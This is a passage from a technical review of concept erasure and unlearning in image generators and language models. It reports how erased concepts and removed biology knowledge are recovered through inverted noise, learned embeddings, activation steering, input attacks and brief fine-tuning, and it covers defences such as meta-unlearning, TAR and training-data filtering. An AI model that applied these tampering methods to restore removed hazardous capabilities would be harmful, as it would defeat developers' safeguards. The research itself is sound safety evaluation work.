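| Embedding learned on the edited model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Inverted noise from the unedited model, empty prompt | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Inverted noise from the edited model, empty prompt | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

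Receler's training protected it against adversarial prompts and against embeddings learned on another model, but not against inverted noise. Access to the edited weights matters a lot for attacks that use embeddings, but hardly at all for attacks on UCE that use inverted noise, which anyone with the unedited Stable Diffusion could prepare.

An empty prompt recovered more than a prompt that named the object. That fits avoidance, because the name triggers the edit. But it also fits another explanation, in which the edit hardly acts without the name and the model just reproduces a picture already encoded in the noise. Weng and colleagues write that inverted noise "inherently preserves concept-related information". About a fifth of the way through denoising, their proposed defence finds the region associated with the concept and replaces it with fresh noise. This reduced recovery from 92.9% to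 35.1% for ESD and from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE, so much of the object evidently came from that part of the input.

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, make the boldest claim from inversion. They took models edited by nine methods, inverted pictures of the erased concepts and reproduced them accurately, with a typical error of about 14 or less on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. They then asked whether the starting noise was plausible as random noise. Their measure is a ratio:

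$$d = \frac{\text{distance of the erased pictures' noise from random noise}}{\text{distance of ordinary pictures' noise from random noise}}$$

Here "distance" compares the distributions of likelihoods. A ratio of 1 means the noise behind pictures of the erased concept is as plausible as the noise behind ordinary photographs. A successful erasure should give a high ratio. The highest they found was 2.49, for ESD on parachutes, and some ratios were below 1. They conclude that erased models retain the concept.

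There are two problems with this. A deterministic sampler is close to reversible, so there should be some starting noise for almost any picture, including one of something the model never learned. Rusanovsky and colleagues even reached the same picture from many starting points derived from other pictures. This leaves the likelihood to carry the argument, and for standard Gaussian noise the negative log-likelihood is

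$$-\log p(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

which depends only on the length of the vector $z$. A faint outline of a church, rescaled to the right length, is as likely by this measure as pure static. Their definition of memory is also broad. It covers anything the model can generate, whether from training or by generalising. On that definition the result is correct, but it is weak evidence that an edit left knowledge of churches behind.

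Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, ran five attacks against nine erasure methods on six concepts. The two attacks that start from a picture recovered the concept 71.3% and 70.4% of the time on average, while the three that change the prompt recovered it 52.2%, 11.1% and 7.3% of the time. The 70.4% is for their own attack, which optimises the starting noise. It produces 30 candidate pictures per prompt and prefers those in which the detector finds the concept, so 70.4% is the share of prompts for which the detector found the concept in at least one of the 30 pictures.

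A low recovery rate may only mean that the attack was bad. The attack that averaged 7.3% did worse than ordinary prompts against seven of the nine methods. UCE's pictures, for example, showed the concept 31.3% of the time with ordinary prompts and 17.1% under this attack. The attack's prompts had drifted so far that the pictures barely matched the original request.

### Putting the activations back

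In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) intervene inside the network instead. They run the original and edited models on pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat and a dog in the same street. They then use a sparse autoencoder, trained on the original model's activations, to find features that respond less to the concept after the edit. They combine the original model's responses on a few dozen of these features into one direction and add it to the edited model's activations at every step and location. The prompts and weights stay the same, and the test scenes differ from those used to find the direction. The audit needs full access to both models.

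They counted the concept as recovered in 40 of the 67 combinations of concept and erasure method they could test. Recovery succeeded in 26 of 28 combinations involving objects or nudity, but only 14 of 39 involving art styles, characters or logos. After erasure with UCE, a detector found cats in 76% of pictures made with the selected features, and Van Gogh's style in 15%. With random features instead, both rates were 0%.

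Styles are not necessarily easier to remove. An ordinary steering vector succeeded on 37% of style pictures, compared with 24% for the sparse direction, even though across all concepts the steering vector succeeded on 20% and the sparse direction on 40%. Style may be too diffuse for a few dozen features to represent. When Shi and colleagues ran the noise probe with only one picture per prompt, it succeeded 4% of the time, which suggests that Lu and colleagues' results with it depended a good deal on the 24 attempts.

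The count of 40 is generous because it includes any combination that passed under either of two rules for choosing layers. Shi and colleagues also call the results exploratory, since they had reused test scenes while developing the method. When they fixed everything in advance and used new pictures, cats returned after UCE in 7 of 48 cases, compared with none of 48 for random features. That difference of about 15 percentage points was below their threshold of 20. A small trial on FLUX gave 11 of 48, compared with 8 of 48 for random features. Some of the pictures that passed the detector showed cat fur but no cat. Human judges were stricter, but still found both the cat and the requested scene in 10 of 20 pictures from one sample, compared with 1 of 20 for random features. So the effect is real, at least for cats, but its size is uncertain.

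### Does a robust edit have to do damage?

In Lu and colleagues' comparison of seven erasure methods, those that better resist textual inversion tend to be less accurate on other concepts. The correlation between recovery by textual inversion and accuracy on other concepts is about 0.92. For example, STEREO resists textual inversion far better than UCE, but its accuracy on other concepts is 52.8%, compared with 75.0% for UCE.

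A plausible reason is that churches share towers, windows and stonework with other buildings. An edit that makes churches hard to draw from any input has to weaken some of these shared parts, while an edit to the word "church" can leave them intact.

The later comparison by Li and colleagues suggests the trade-off is less strict. They measured general damage by how well pictures matched 200 everyday captions. Across their nine methods, the correlation between that score and the average recovery rate is only about 0.25.

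| Method | Average recovery under five attacks (%) | Match to everyday captions (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 61.4 | 25.65 |
| AEGIS | 59.1 | 24.40 |
| ESD | 52.7 | 24.99 |
| AdvUnlearn | 30.1 | 25.25 |
| STEREO | 28.1 | 24.74 |
| CeFlune (their own) | 23.7 | 24.57 |

AdvUnlearn beats ESD on both measures, and AEGIS does badly on both. Everyday captions are an easy test because most have nothing to do with the erased concept, but AdvUnlearn also did less harm than ESD to concepts close to the erased one. After each method erased Van Gogh, other painters' styles were missing from 27.2% of AdvUnlearn's pictures and 37.0% of ESD's, compared with 6.2% for the original model. UCE did the least harm, at 12.8%. Better training can evidently improve robustness somewhat without causing more damage, though the most robust methods still cause some.

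A damaged model can also appear robust. When Li and colleagues ran SAeUron, the model lost Van Gogh's style completely, along with every unrelated object they tested. This conflicts so sharply with SAeUron's published results that the settings were probably unsuitable. Still, a model in that state would pass every recovery test, so a recovery rate needs to be reported with a measure of what the model can still draw.

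### The same questions asked of text

Researchers were already testing edited language models in similar ways in 2023, when Vaidehi Patil, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal recovered supposedly deleted facts by rephrasing prompts and by reading the models' hidden states (*Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*). In 2024, Aengus Lynch and colleagues examined a Llama 2 model that its developers had trained to forget Harry Potter (*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*). The forgetting held up well on the developers' own measure, but the model did about as well as the original on Harry Potter questions, and its hidden states represented the knowledge about as well too. The model had also lost knowledge of related subjects.

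In the same year, Leo Schwinn and colleagues optimised embeddings directly, in *Soft Prompt Threats*, and extracted supposedly deleted information from edited language models. Their method is close to textual inversion but aims to produce text instead of a picture. Jakub Łucki and colleagues, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, then showed that prompt attacks others had reported as ineffective could work against unlearning when applied carefully. They also recovered most of the lost ability in models edited with RMU by removing certain directions from the activations. A later tampering study by Che and colleagues compared input attacks with attacks that change the model itself.

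The evidence on whether erased knowledge remains in hidden states is mixed. Simple classifiers found little of it after ELM, but more in the Harry Potter model. Failing to find the knowledge does not prove it was removed, because a more complex classifier might detect it. Even if a classifier does detect it, the model may not be able to use it.

Lu and colleagues do not compare their probes with tests on text. In the table, "both tested" means separate studies have tried closely related inputs or interventions on each kind of model. The other pairings are analogies.

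| Image probe | Nearest test for text | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised prompt | Optimised or jailbreak prompt | Both tested |
| Textual inversion | Optimised embeddings in the prompt | Both tested |
| Adding a direction to the activations | Removing a direction that blocks the knowledge | Both tested, with opposite operations |
| Inpainting | Supplying part of a passage and asking for the rest | Analogy |
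| Completing the original model's picture | Continuing an answer that the original model began | Analogy |
| Added noise | Sampling many answers with more randomness | Analogy |
| Steering by a classifier | Reading hidden states with a classifier | Analogy: one changes the output, the other only measures |
| Tracing what replaces the concept | Comparing answers as the edit gets stronger | Analogy |
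| Inverted starting noise | None in an autoregressive model | – |

Inverted noise, in the last row, gives some of the highest recovery rates for images. An autoregressive model has no initial grid of noise in which someone could encode a whole answer, so these rates don't predict how easily erased text would return.

### How much of the concept was in the input?

If a model draws a church from a detailed description of one, it may be using only a general ability to draw. This objection is especially strong for textual inversion, which people also use to make a generator draw a particular object from their own pictures. Success with such an object can't show that the model knew it beforehand. The same objection applies to the classifier that Lu and colleagues added in the final version of their paper. It recovered traces from models that had resisted other probes, but the classifier had itself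 learned what the concept looks like and steered every step towards it.

Inputs differ greatly in how much information they can carry. An optimised prompt is a short string of tokens. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a learned embedding has 768 numbers for each artificial word, and the starting noise has 16,384, as many as the compressed picture. A learned embedding also has to work in new pictures with fresh random noise, while inverted noise only has to reproduce the picture it came from. Recovery by embedding is therefore better evidence that the model retains the concept, although both methods can have recovery rates above 90%.

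The objection cannot explain all of the results. In the completion probe, each edited model finished pictures that the same original model had begun. After five steps, the UCE model produced the erased object 42.7% of the time and the gradient ascent model 1.1%. If the half-finished pictures had contained everything needed, these rates should have been much closer. In the noise probe, which supplies no picture, the ordinary prompt still brought some concepts back.

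In Shi and colleagues' controls, directions made from random features or from another concept succeeded only 2% and 4% of the time, respectively, so merely disturbing the network is not enough to bring the concept back. But the direction they used to restore the concept could also produce it without any mention in the prompt. Because that direction came from the original model, it may have carried the concept into the edited one. Shi and colleagues accept this possibility and leave open how much of the concept the edited model had retained.

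None of the image comparisons above includes a necessary control, a model trained from the start without the concept. Suppose an embedding brings churches back in 71% of an edited model's pictures. If the same procedure produced churches in 65% of pictures from a model never trained on them, the edit would have removed nearly everything that training on churches had added. If it produced them in 5%, the edited model would still have most of that knowledge. Training the control model would be expensive at the scale of Stable Diffusion. The comparison would also need care, because the control model might still assemble a church from related pictures, as with Spiderman.

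With language models, it is easier to check whether an input recovers erased knowledge or supplies it. If the input contains the answer to a biology question, a correct response shows only that the model can read. Researchers can avoid this problem by optimising an input on one set of questions and then testing it on questions about unrelated facts. If the WMDP-Bio score on the new questions rises from 25% to near its level before the edit, the input can hardly have supplied the answers. The facts were still in the weights, and the edit had only kept the model from using them.

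## Does further training bring an erased concept back?

If an edit suppresses a concept but leaves it in the model's weights, further training might bring it back, even when the training data has nothing to do with the concept. People often train released models further to add a style or a skill, and most of them have no interest in what the developer erased. Others train on examples of the erased concept to restore it. A model that paints like Van Gogh after training on his paintings may have learned the style afresh, but if cars were erased and the model draws them again after training on pictures of lobsters, the cars must have come from what was left in the weights.

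### Training on something else

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) call the accidental return of an erased concept "concept resurgence". They edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven erasure methods and trained each edited model for 1,000 steps on harmless pictures. In one task they erased 100 celebrities and trained on 250 pictures of ten others. In another they erased cars, ships and birds and trained on pictures of things such as bees, roses and lobsters. In a third they erased Iron Man and trained on pictures of characters such as Gandalf.

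Five of the methods use fine-tuning. SDD and EraseDiff work much like ESD, while SalUn and SHS train only the weights that matter most for the concept. MACE combines an algebraic edit like UCE's with LoRA training. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which an automated judge detected the erased concept, before and after the harmless training.

| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after | Iron Man, before | Iron Man, after |
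|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 35.5 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| SalUn | 36.3 | 93.9 | 83.1 | 91.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| SHS | 7.5 | 89.3 | 39.9 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 13.3 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 36.7 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 26.7 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

This is some of the best evidence that erasure by fine-tuning leaves the concept in the model. EraseDiff's objects came back almost completely, even though lobsters have little in common with cars. The celebrity results are weaker evidence because other celebrities are arguably related to the erased ones. The Iron Man figures come from few pictures, so they have wide margins of error. In a fourth task, which covered violent and hateful imagery, detection rose from 54.7% to 84.0% for ESD. It barely moved for UCE (64.9% to 67.0%),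 which had hardly erased anything.

On Stable Diffusion 2.1, Suriyakumar and colleagues tested only ESD, SDD and UCE, on three of the tasks. The celebrity results were similar. ESD went from 29.1% to 92.9% and UCE from 0.2% to 0.4%. However, Iron Man did not return after being erased with ESD. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by George and colleagues that also found erased concepts returning after unrelated training.

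A little further training can bring an erased concept back. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, 20 training steps brought some of them back. Erasing more concepts sharply increased the return with ESD, but not with the other six methods. On fewer than 1% of prompts, a model drew an erased object when the prompt named something else, such as a car when asked for an aeroplane.

UCE's resistance is surprising because a learned embedding easily brings back the concepts it erased. UCE also faced the harshest test. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained all of its weights because LoRA, which they used on most of the other models, had not brought the erased concepts back. Training only the cross-attention layers, which UCE edits, did not bring the celebrities back either.

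Further training can still weaken UCE's erasure, though. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used UCE to erase nudity, which is harder to tie to particular words than a celebrity's name. After 300 steps of training on harmless pictures, the nudity detection rate rose from 16.9% to 26.8%.

### Why unrelated training can undo an edit

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain resurgence with a simplified diffusion model, in which a single matrix $W$ predicts the noise in a picture $x_t$ as $Wx_t$. The erased concept occupies a set of directions $C$, and erasure is complete when $W$ predicts nothing in those directions. The new training data pushes the weights along another set of directions, $S$. They derive a lower bound on how hard this training pushes into the erased directions:

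$$\lVert P_C \nabla_W L_t \rVert \ge 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

The left side is the size of the gradient inside $C$. On the right, $1-\alpha_t$ is the share of noise in the picture, and $\gamma$ measures the overlap between $S$ and $C$. If each set is a single direction, $\gamma$ is the squared cosine of the angle between them. At 60 degrees $\gamma$ is 0.25, so with a noise share of 0.64 the size of the gradient inside $C$ is at least 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8. The bound is zero only at an exact right angle, which is unlikely in practice. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that some return is inevitable.

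A second bound covers how far the weights move in response. They move farther in directions where the new pictures vary little, because the loss is flatter there. With a noise share of 0.04, the same push moves the weights about seven times as far in a direction with variance 0.1 as in one with variance 1.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, when there are several training directions, $\gamma$ is the smallest overlap any of them has with the concept, so a single direction at right angles to the concept makes the bound zero. Second, in the lemma behind the bound, the push along an erased direction is $2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$ whatever the new pictures show. This is because a matrix that predicts no noise in some direction is wrong about every noisy picture, so any training will correct it.

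A model can also regain weight in a direction without drawing the erased concept again. If the new pictures don't vary in that direction, the model learns to treat everything there as noise and remove it. The theory therefore explains why the erased weights change, but not why particular faces come back. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether it extends to nonlinear models.

The two-number example of UCE shows how overlap could restore a concept. The edit moved Van Gogh from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) and an unprotected artist from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.3, 1.1). Suppose someone then trains the matrix on the second artist until that artist's output returns to (0.6, 0.8). Gradient descent adds (0.3, −0.3) to the artist's output. Van Gogh's input has an overlap of 0.6 with the artist's, so the same update adds 0.6 times as much to Van Gogh's output, which becomes (0.68, 0.32). This moves Van Gogh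 36% of the way back to (1, 0), even though the training used none of his pictures.

Training on the protected artist at (0, 1) would change nothing, because the edited matrix already gives the right output for that artist. UCE may resist harmless training for the same reason, since it leaves most other concepts intact and there is little for the training to repair. ESD damages other concepts more, and training that repairs them could also restore the erased one. This would also fit the finding that erased concepts returned more strongly after ESD had erased many of them.

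Whether an erased concept returns also depends on which weights the edit changed. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) compared the two versions of ESD. Van Gogh's style stayed erased after further training when the edit had changed only the cross-attention weights, but returned when it had changed the U-Net's other weights. The paper attributes this to ordinary fine-tuning updating those other weights, which directly reverses the edit. Objects came back sooner than styles, and a golf ball returned after training on only 50 pictures. Suriyakumar and colleagues likewise found that editing the cross-attention weights did most to prevent concepts from returning.

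### Training on the concept itself

UCE holds up much less well when the training data includes the erased concept. In November 2026, Li and colleagues added small LoRA matrices to the U-Nets of six edited models and trained the matrices on captioned Van Gogh-style pictures generated by the original Stable Diffusion. Training ran for 100 steps with one picture per step, so it used at most 100 pictures for each model.

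After further training, a classifier found the style in 81.5% to 98.5% of pictures from ESD, UCE and two other methods. For CeFlune, the paper's own method, the share rose from 1% to 93.5% in 50 steps and to 100% by the end. UCE had erased less of the style than the others, since 56.5% of its pictures already showed the style before this training. The test was lenient because it counted the style as present if the artist was among the classifier's ten most likely.

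This is compatible with UCE's resistance to harmless training. Captioned Van Gogh pictures supply the link between name and style that UCE removed, whereas pictures of other celebrities contain no information about what an erased name should look like. In the two-number example, training on Van Gogh's own input restores (1, 0) completely. The two experiments also differ in that one erased faces very thoroughly and the other erased a style rather badly.

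AdvUnlearn was the exception in Li and colleagues' test. Van Gogh's style appeared in 8% of the model's pictures before further training and in only 27.5% afterward. AdvUnlearn edits the text encoder, which stayed frozen during the further training, so the U-Net had to learn what the altered encoding of Van Gogh's name meant. Someone with the weights could avoid this difficulty by training the encoder too.

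*Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) restored ten kinds of object by two methods. One reverses ESD's training target, so that the model moves towards the concept. The other is DreamBooth, a common way to personalise an image generator by tying a new word to a few example pictures. The table gives the average percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the object, which was 74.9% for the original model.

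| Erasure | After erasure | After reversed ESD training | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.5 | 76.7 | 47.0 |
| UCE | 11.2 | 48.8 | 58.3 |

In a timing test on a single graphics card, DreamBooth took about four minutes, and reversed ESD took about six. Newer image generators have the same weakness. *Concept Score Relearning* (2026) recovered erased styles and other concepts from both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1-dev, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net.

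These experiments show that a person with the weights can easily undo the edits, which is what matters for an open-weight model. They are weaker evidence that the concept had stayed in the model, because the training may have taught it again. DreamBooth's results on styles suggest that it did teach the model some of the style, because similarity rose far above the original model's level. The score for similarity to Caravaggio's style was 0.226 for the original model, 0.099 after ESD and 0.971 after DreamBooth.

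### Eight methods and eleven attacks on a language model

The most thorough comparison for text is by Che, Casper, Gandikota and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to remove biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of the model during each method's training. They also included one publicly released model, for a total of 65 edited models.

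The researchers then tried to recover the knowledge in eleven ways. Five changed only the input, and two altered the model's embeddings or activations. The other four changed its weights by deleting some of them, LoRA training on Wikipedia text, LoRA training on biology papers, or full training on biology papers. For the attacks on inputs and activations, the researchers optimised one change to work across all questions, so that the change itself could not supply the answers.

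The table shows the best version from each method. The first three numeric columns are WMDP-Bio scores. MT-Bench grades long written answers, here out of 10.

| Method | WMDP-Bio after the edit (%) | Best input attack (%) | Best tampering attack (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 | 7.8 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 59 | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 | 7.6 |
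| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 | 6.8 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 60 | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 59 | 7.1 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 63 | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 52 | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting trains the model so that its activations on the unwanted topic are at right angles to the original ones. PB&J projects out directions that matter for the topic, and gradient difference raises the loss on unwanted text while keeping it low on other text.

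The best of five input attacks gained only two points against representation rerouting, so a developer who tested only inputs might have released the model with some confidence. Further training gained 40 points. ELM's score rose from 24% to 38% under the best input attack and to 71% under the best tampering attack, slightly above the original model's 70%. Either the classifiers that had found so little knowledge in ELM's activations missed what was there, or this version of ELM, which Che and colleagues trained on fewer passages, erased less thoroughly.

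They report that 16 training steps or fewer were enough to reverse the edits, although their appendix lists 25 to 50 steps for some runs. A single step on 64 excerpts from harmless biology papers, at most about 33,000 tokens in total, raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. So little text could hardly have taught the model that much biology, so most of the knowledge must have survived the edit.

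Further training can also help test a hosted model whose users can only send prompts. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of LoRA and full training on biology papers recovered at least as much as the best input attack. The UK AI Security Institute then ran an attack that most of the team had no access to, and further training did at least as well on 60 of the 65. A developer could therefore use a short round of training to estimate cautiously what an unknown prompt might recover. However, all 65 models descend from one small language model, and others may behave differently.

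### Accidental return in language models

Researchers study the accidental return of erased material in language models at least as closely as in image models, and call it benign relearning. Hu and colleagues published an early paper on it in 2024, the same year as *Unstable Unlearning*. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a model that unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then produced it again after training on descriptions of the characters. It also cites Deeb and Roger, who found that training on subjects such as chemistry undid the unlearning of business questions.

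Language model researchers have studied more closely which harmless data can bring erased material back. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for testing this, found that every set of harmless text it tested brought back some of the erased material, and that text with more overlap brought back more. It also notes that models made to unlearn biology articles regained some of the knowledge after training on general-purpose data.

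*Rethinking Benign Relearning* argues that similar sentence structure does more to bring erased text back than a shared topic, which is the usual explanation. Training on sentences built like the erased ones produced gradients in nearly the same direction as training on the erased text. This might explain the chemistry result, since business and chemistry questions can share a format. According to *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), the proposed defence is to paraphrase the text to be forgotten, so that the edit doesn't depend on one phrasing.

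The theory is at a similar stage in both fields. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains benign relearning by how strongly training on one text changes the probabilities a model assigns to another, which resembles the overlap in the linear diffusion model. But this explanation covers only knowledge gained through fine-tuning, and most of a language model's biology knowledge comes from pretraining, as does an image model's knowledge of churches.

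*When Forgotten Facts Return* also includes the control that *Unstable Unlearning* lacks. This is a model retrained without the forgotten facts and then given the same further training as the edited model. The models are small and store facts as links between entities, but the paper describes an earlier study with the same design that used vision models. In that study, training on the retained data alone restored the forgotten material for most methods, while the retrained model stayed robust.

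### Training a model to resist being trained

Researchers have tried to make edits last by simulating an attacker during training. Gao and colleagues call their version for image models meta-unlearning. At each step, they copy the edited model, train the copy on the erased concept for a few steps, and measure how well it has relearned the concept. They then adjust the original weights so that a copy trained this way would relearn the concept less well.

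They also try to make relearning destructive. To first order, their method reduces two quantities, the size of the gradient on the erased concept and the product

$$\nabla L(\text{erased})^{\top}\,\nabla L(\text{retained})$$

A small gradient on the erased concept makes relearning it slow. If that gradient has a negative inner product with the gradient on related concepts the developer kept, a training step that improves the model on the erased concept makes it worse on the related ones. Someone who tried to restore the concept would then damage the model.

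Meta-unlearning slows relearning but does not stop it. In these tests, nudity was erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the model was then trained for 300 steps on either a varied set of pictures showing nudity or harmless pictures. The table gives the percentage of the model's pictures that a detector flagged for nudity after this training. The detector flagged 97.2% of the unedited model's pictures.

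| Erasure | On the concept | On the concept, with meta-unlearning | On harmless pictures | On harmless pictures, with meta-unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, weak | 34.5 | 26.1 | 14.8 | 4.2 |
| SDD | 54.2 | 48.6 | 18.3 | 7.7 |
| UCE | 36.6 | 25.4 | 26.8 | 4.2 |
| RECE | 22.5 | 13.4 | 7.7 | 5.6 |

The method protects better against accidental return than against a determined attacker, even though it simulates only the attacker. Part of the gain comes from stronger initial erasure. For example, UCE's rate before any further training fell from 16.9% to 1.4%. Ordinary pictures lost little quality. FID rose from 17.6 to 19.2 for UCE and by about one point for weak ESD, but it improved for one of the stronger ESD settings.

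The evidence for the planned self-destruction is less convincing. After one step of training on the erased concept, a model prompted for a woman produced nothing human. By the twelfth step it could produce women again, though not well. Gao and colleagues also report success with SpongeBob, Snoopy and two painters' styles on the larger model SDXL, but they show only sample pictures, made after 100 steps.

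The corresponding method for text is TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024. It also trains the model against a simulated attacker who fine-tunes it. In Che and colleagues' comparison, only TAR resisted further training, and just one of nine training runs raised its WMDP-Bio score by more than 10 points.

The damage to general ability was much greater than for images. TAR lowered the MMLU score from 64% to 54% and the MT-Bench grade from 7.8 to 1.2, and the model's writing was often not fluent. Che and colleagues call its robustness "unremarkable" because the model was so badly degraded. Better tuning might reduce the damage, but they also cite Qi and colleagues, who showed that defences of this kind are easy to undo. Models trained without the unwanted material have resisted further training for much longer.

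## Is it safer never to train on the unwanted material?

Developers can filter unwanted material out of the training data before the model learns from it. This avoids a problem with edits made after training, which leave much of the knowledge in the weights. But changing the filter means retraining the model, and anyone with the weights can still try to teach the model what developers left out.

In 2022, Stability AI trained version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion on pictures filtered for adult content by a detector that scores how likely each picture is to be unsafe. The model card that Microsoft hosts for version 2.1 lists a cut-off score of 0.1, which it describes as conservative. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the new dataset improved pictures of buildings, interiors and wildlife, but the filter removed too much, so version 2.1 used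 a less restrictive one.

Some users also suspected Stability AI of removing artists' work, because adding an artist's name to a prompt no longer had its usual effect. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests* reports that the company had not selectively removed artists. Emad Mostaque, who ran the company, told critics of the adult-content filter that people could fine-tune the model on adult content themselves. How well filtering the training data protects an open-weight model therefore depends on how much of the removed material people need to restore the missing ability by fine-tuning.

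### Learning to paint from photographs

In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) measured this for painters' styles. They removed photographs from a large collection if the caption mentioned art or CLIP scored the image as similar to art terms, which left 9.11 million. They then checked 10,000 of the remaining pictures by hand. About 70 contained art, mostly sculptures, logos and installations, compared with 315 in a sample from before the filtering. None were paintings, although a sample of that size could easily miss them if the whole collection held fewer than about 2,700. They estimated that a third of the pictures used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4, more than 191 million, contained art.

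They trained an image generator on the photographs from scratch. For its text encoder they chose BERT, which had learned only from text, because CLIP had learned from pictures that included art. Then they took 17 artists and trained a separate set of LoRA matrices on 9 to 50 paintings by each, 22 on average. The loss is

$$L = \lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, c^*, t) - \epsilon \rVert^2 + w\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \rVert^2$$

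where $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\theta'$ for the weights with the LoRA matrices added. The caption $c$ describes what a painting shows, and $c^*$ adds a phrase that stands for the style. The first term is ordinary training on the paintings. The second, with a weight $w$ of 50, keeps the model's predictions unchanged when the prompt lacks the style phrase, so that ordinary prompts still produce photographs.

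In a user study, 42 participants saw three real works by an artist and chose which of two generated pictures better matched the style. They preferred the photograph-trained model to Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name 76.2% of the time. This comparison favours the photograph-trained model, which had just been trained on the artist's paintings, while Stable Diffusion was given only the name. When Ren and colleagues trained the same kind of LoRA matrices on Stable Diffusion, the two models did about equally well. That is stronger evidence, because it means Stable Diffusion gained little from its earlier training on 191 million pictures of art.

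People chose the photograph-trained model over StyleAligned running on Stable Diffusion only 31.5% of the time. StyleAligned copies the style of a reference picture without further training, but it depends on a model trained on art. Its score for similarity to the artist's style was 0.47 on Stable Diffusion and 0.22 on the photograph-trained model, where the LoRA method scored 0.34.

Ren and colleagues also estimated which training pictures had most influenced particular generated pictures. For one in Picasso's style, the five most influential were all paintings from the small set. For those in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, the most influential were photographs. They conclude that restricting the training data may not be enough to protect artists, because so few examples can teach a style.

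Their model is close to the control that most recovery experiments on image models lack. It learned each style from 50 paintings or fewer, so the pictures used to restore Van Gogh's style to edited models, up to 100 per model, might have been enough to teach the style to a model that had never learned it.

### How many pictures does it take?

A filter always misses some pictures, so a developer also needs to know how many are too many. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated this for ordinary training. They assembled four sets of 400 artists or public figures, estimated how many pictures of each were in Stable Diffusion's training data, and generated 1,000 pictures per name. For rare names, the generated pictures hardly resemble the real ones, but the resemblance jumps at some count, which they call the imitation threshold. They located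 the jump with a standard algorithm for detecting changes in a series, and the table gives the thresholds.

| Model | Classical artists | Modern artists | Politicians | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 112 | 198 | 234 | 364 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 185 | 241 | 369 | 527 |

The paper's summary gives a range of 200 to 600 pictures, but the thresholds for classical artists are lower. Van Gogh, with about 213,000 pictures, is far above all of these thresholds. Verma and colleagues suspect that version 2.1 needs more pictures because it has a different text encoder. This may also be why users of version 2 thought artists had disappeared from the data. Politicians may have a lower threshold than celebrities because they appear alone in about twice as many of their pictures.

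These estimates compare different people within one model, so they assume that a rarely pictured artist would be as easy to imitate as a famous one if both appeared in the same number of training pictures. A direct test would require training many models on different numbers of pictures of the same artist. Verma and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $10 million for a single artist.

The thresholds are also much higher than the 22 paintings that were enough in *Opt-In Art*. In ordinary training, a few hundred paintings are scattered among billions of other pictures, while fine-tuning uses the chosen artist's paintings at every step. The thresholds therefore suggest how many pictures a filter can miss before the model learns a style, but not how many someone with the weights would need to teach it one. Even if a couple of thousand paintings had slipped into the photograph collection,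 few artists would have had enough paintings there for the model to learn their style.

### Leaving out the biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text about dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and dangerous uses. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Their strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. A weaker version used a classifier in the final phase to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

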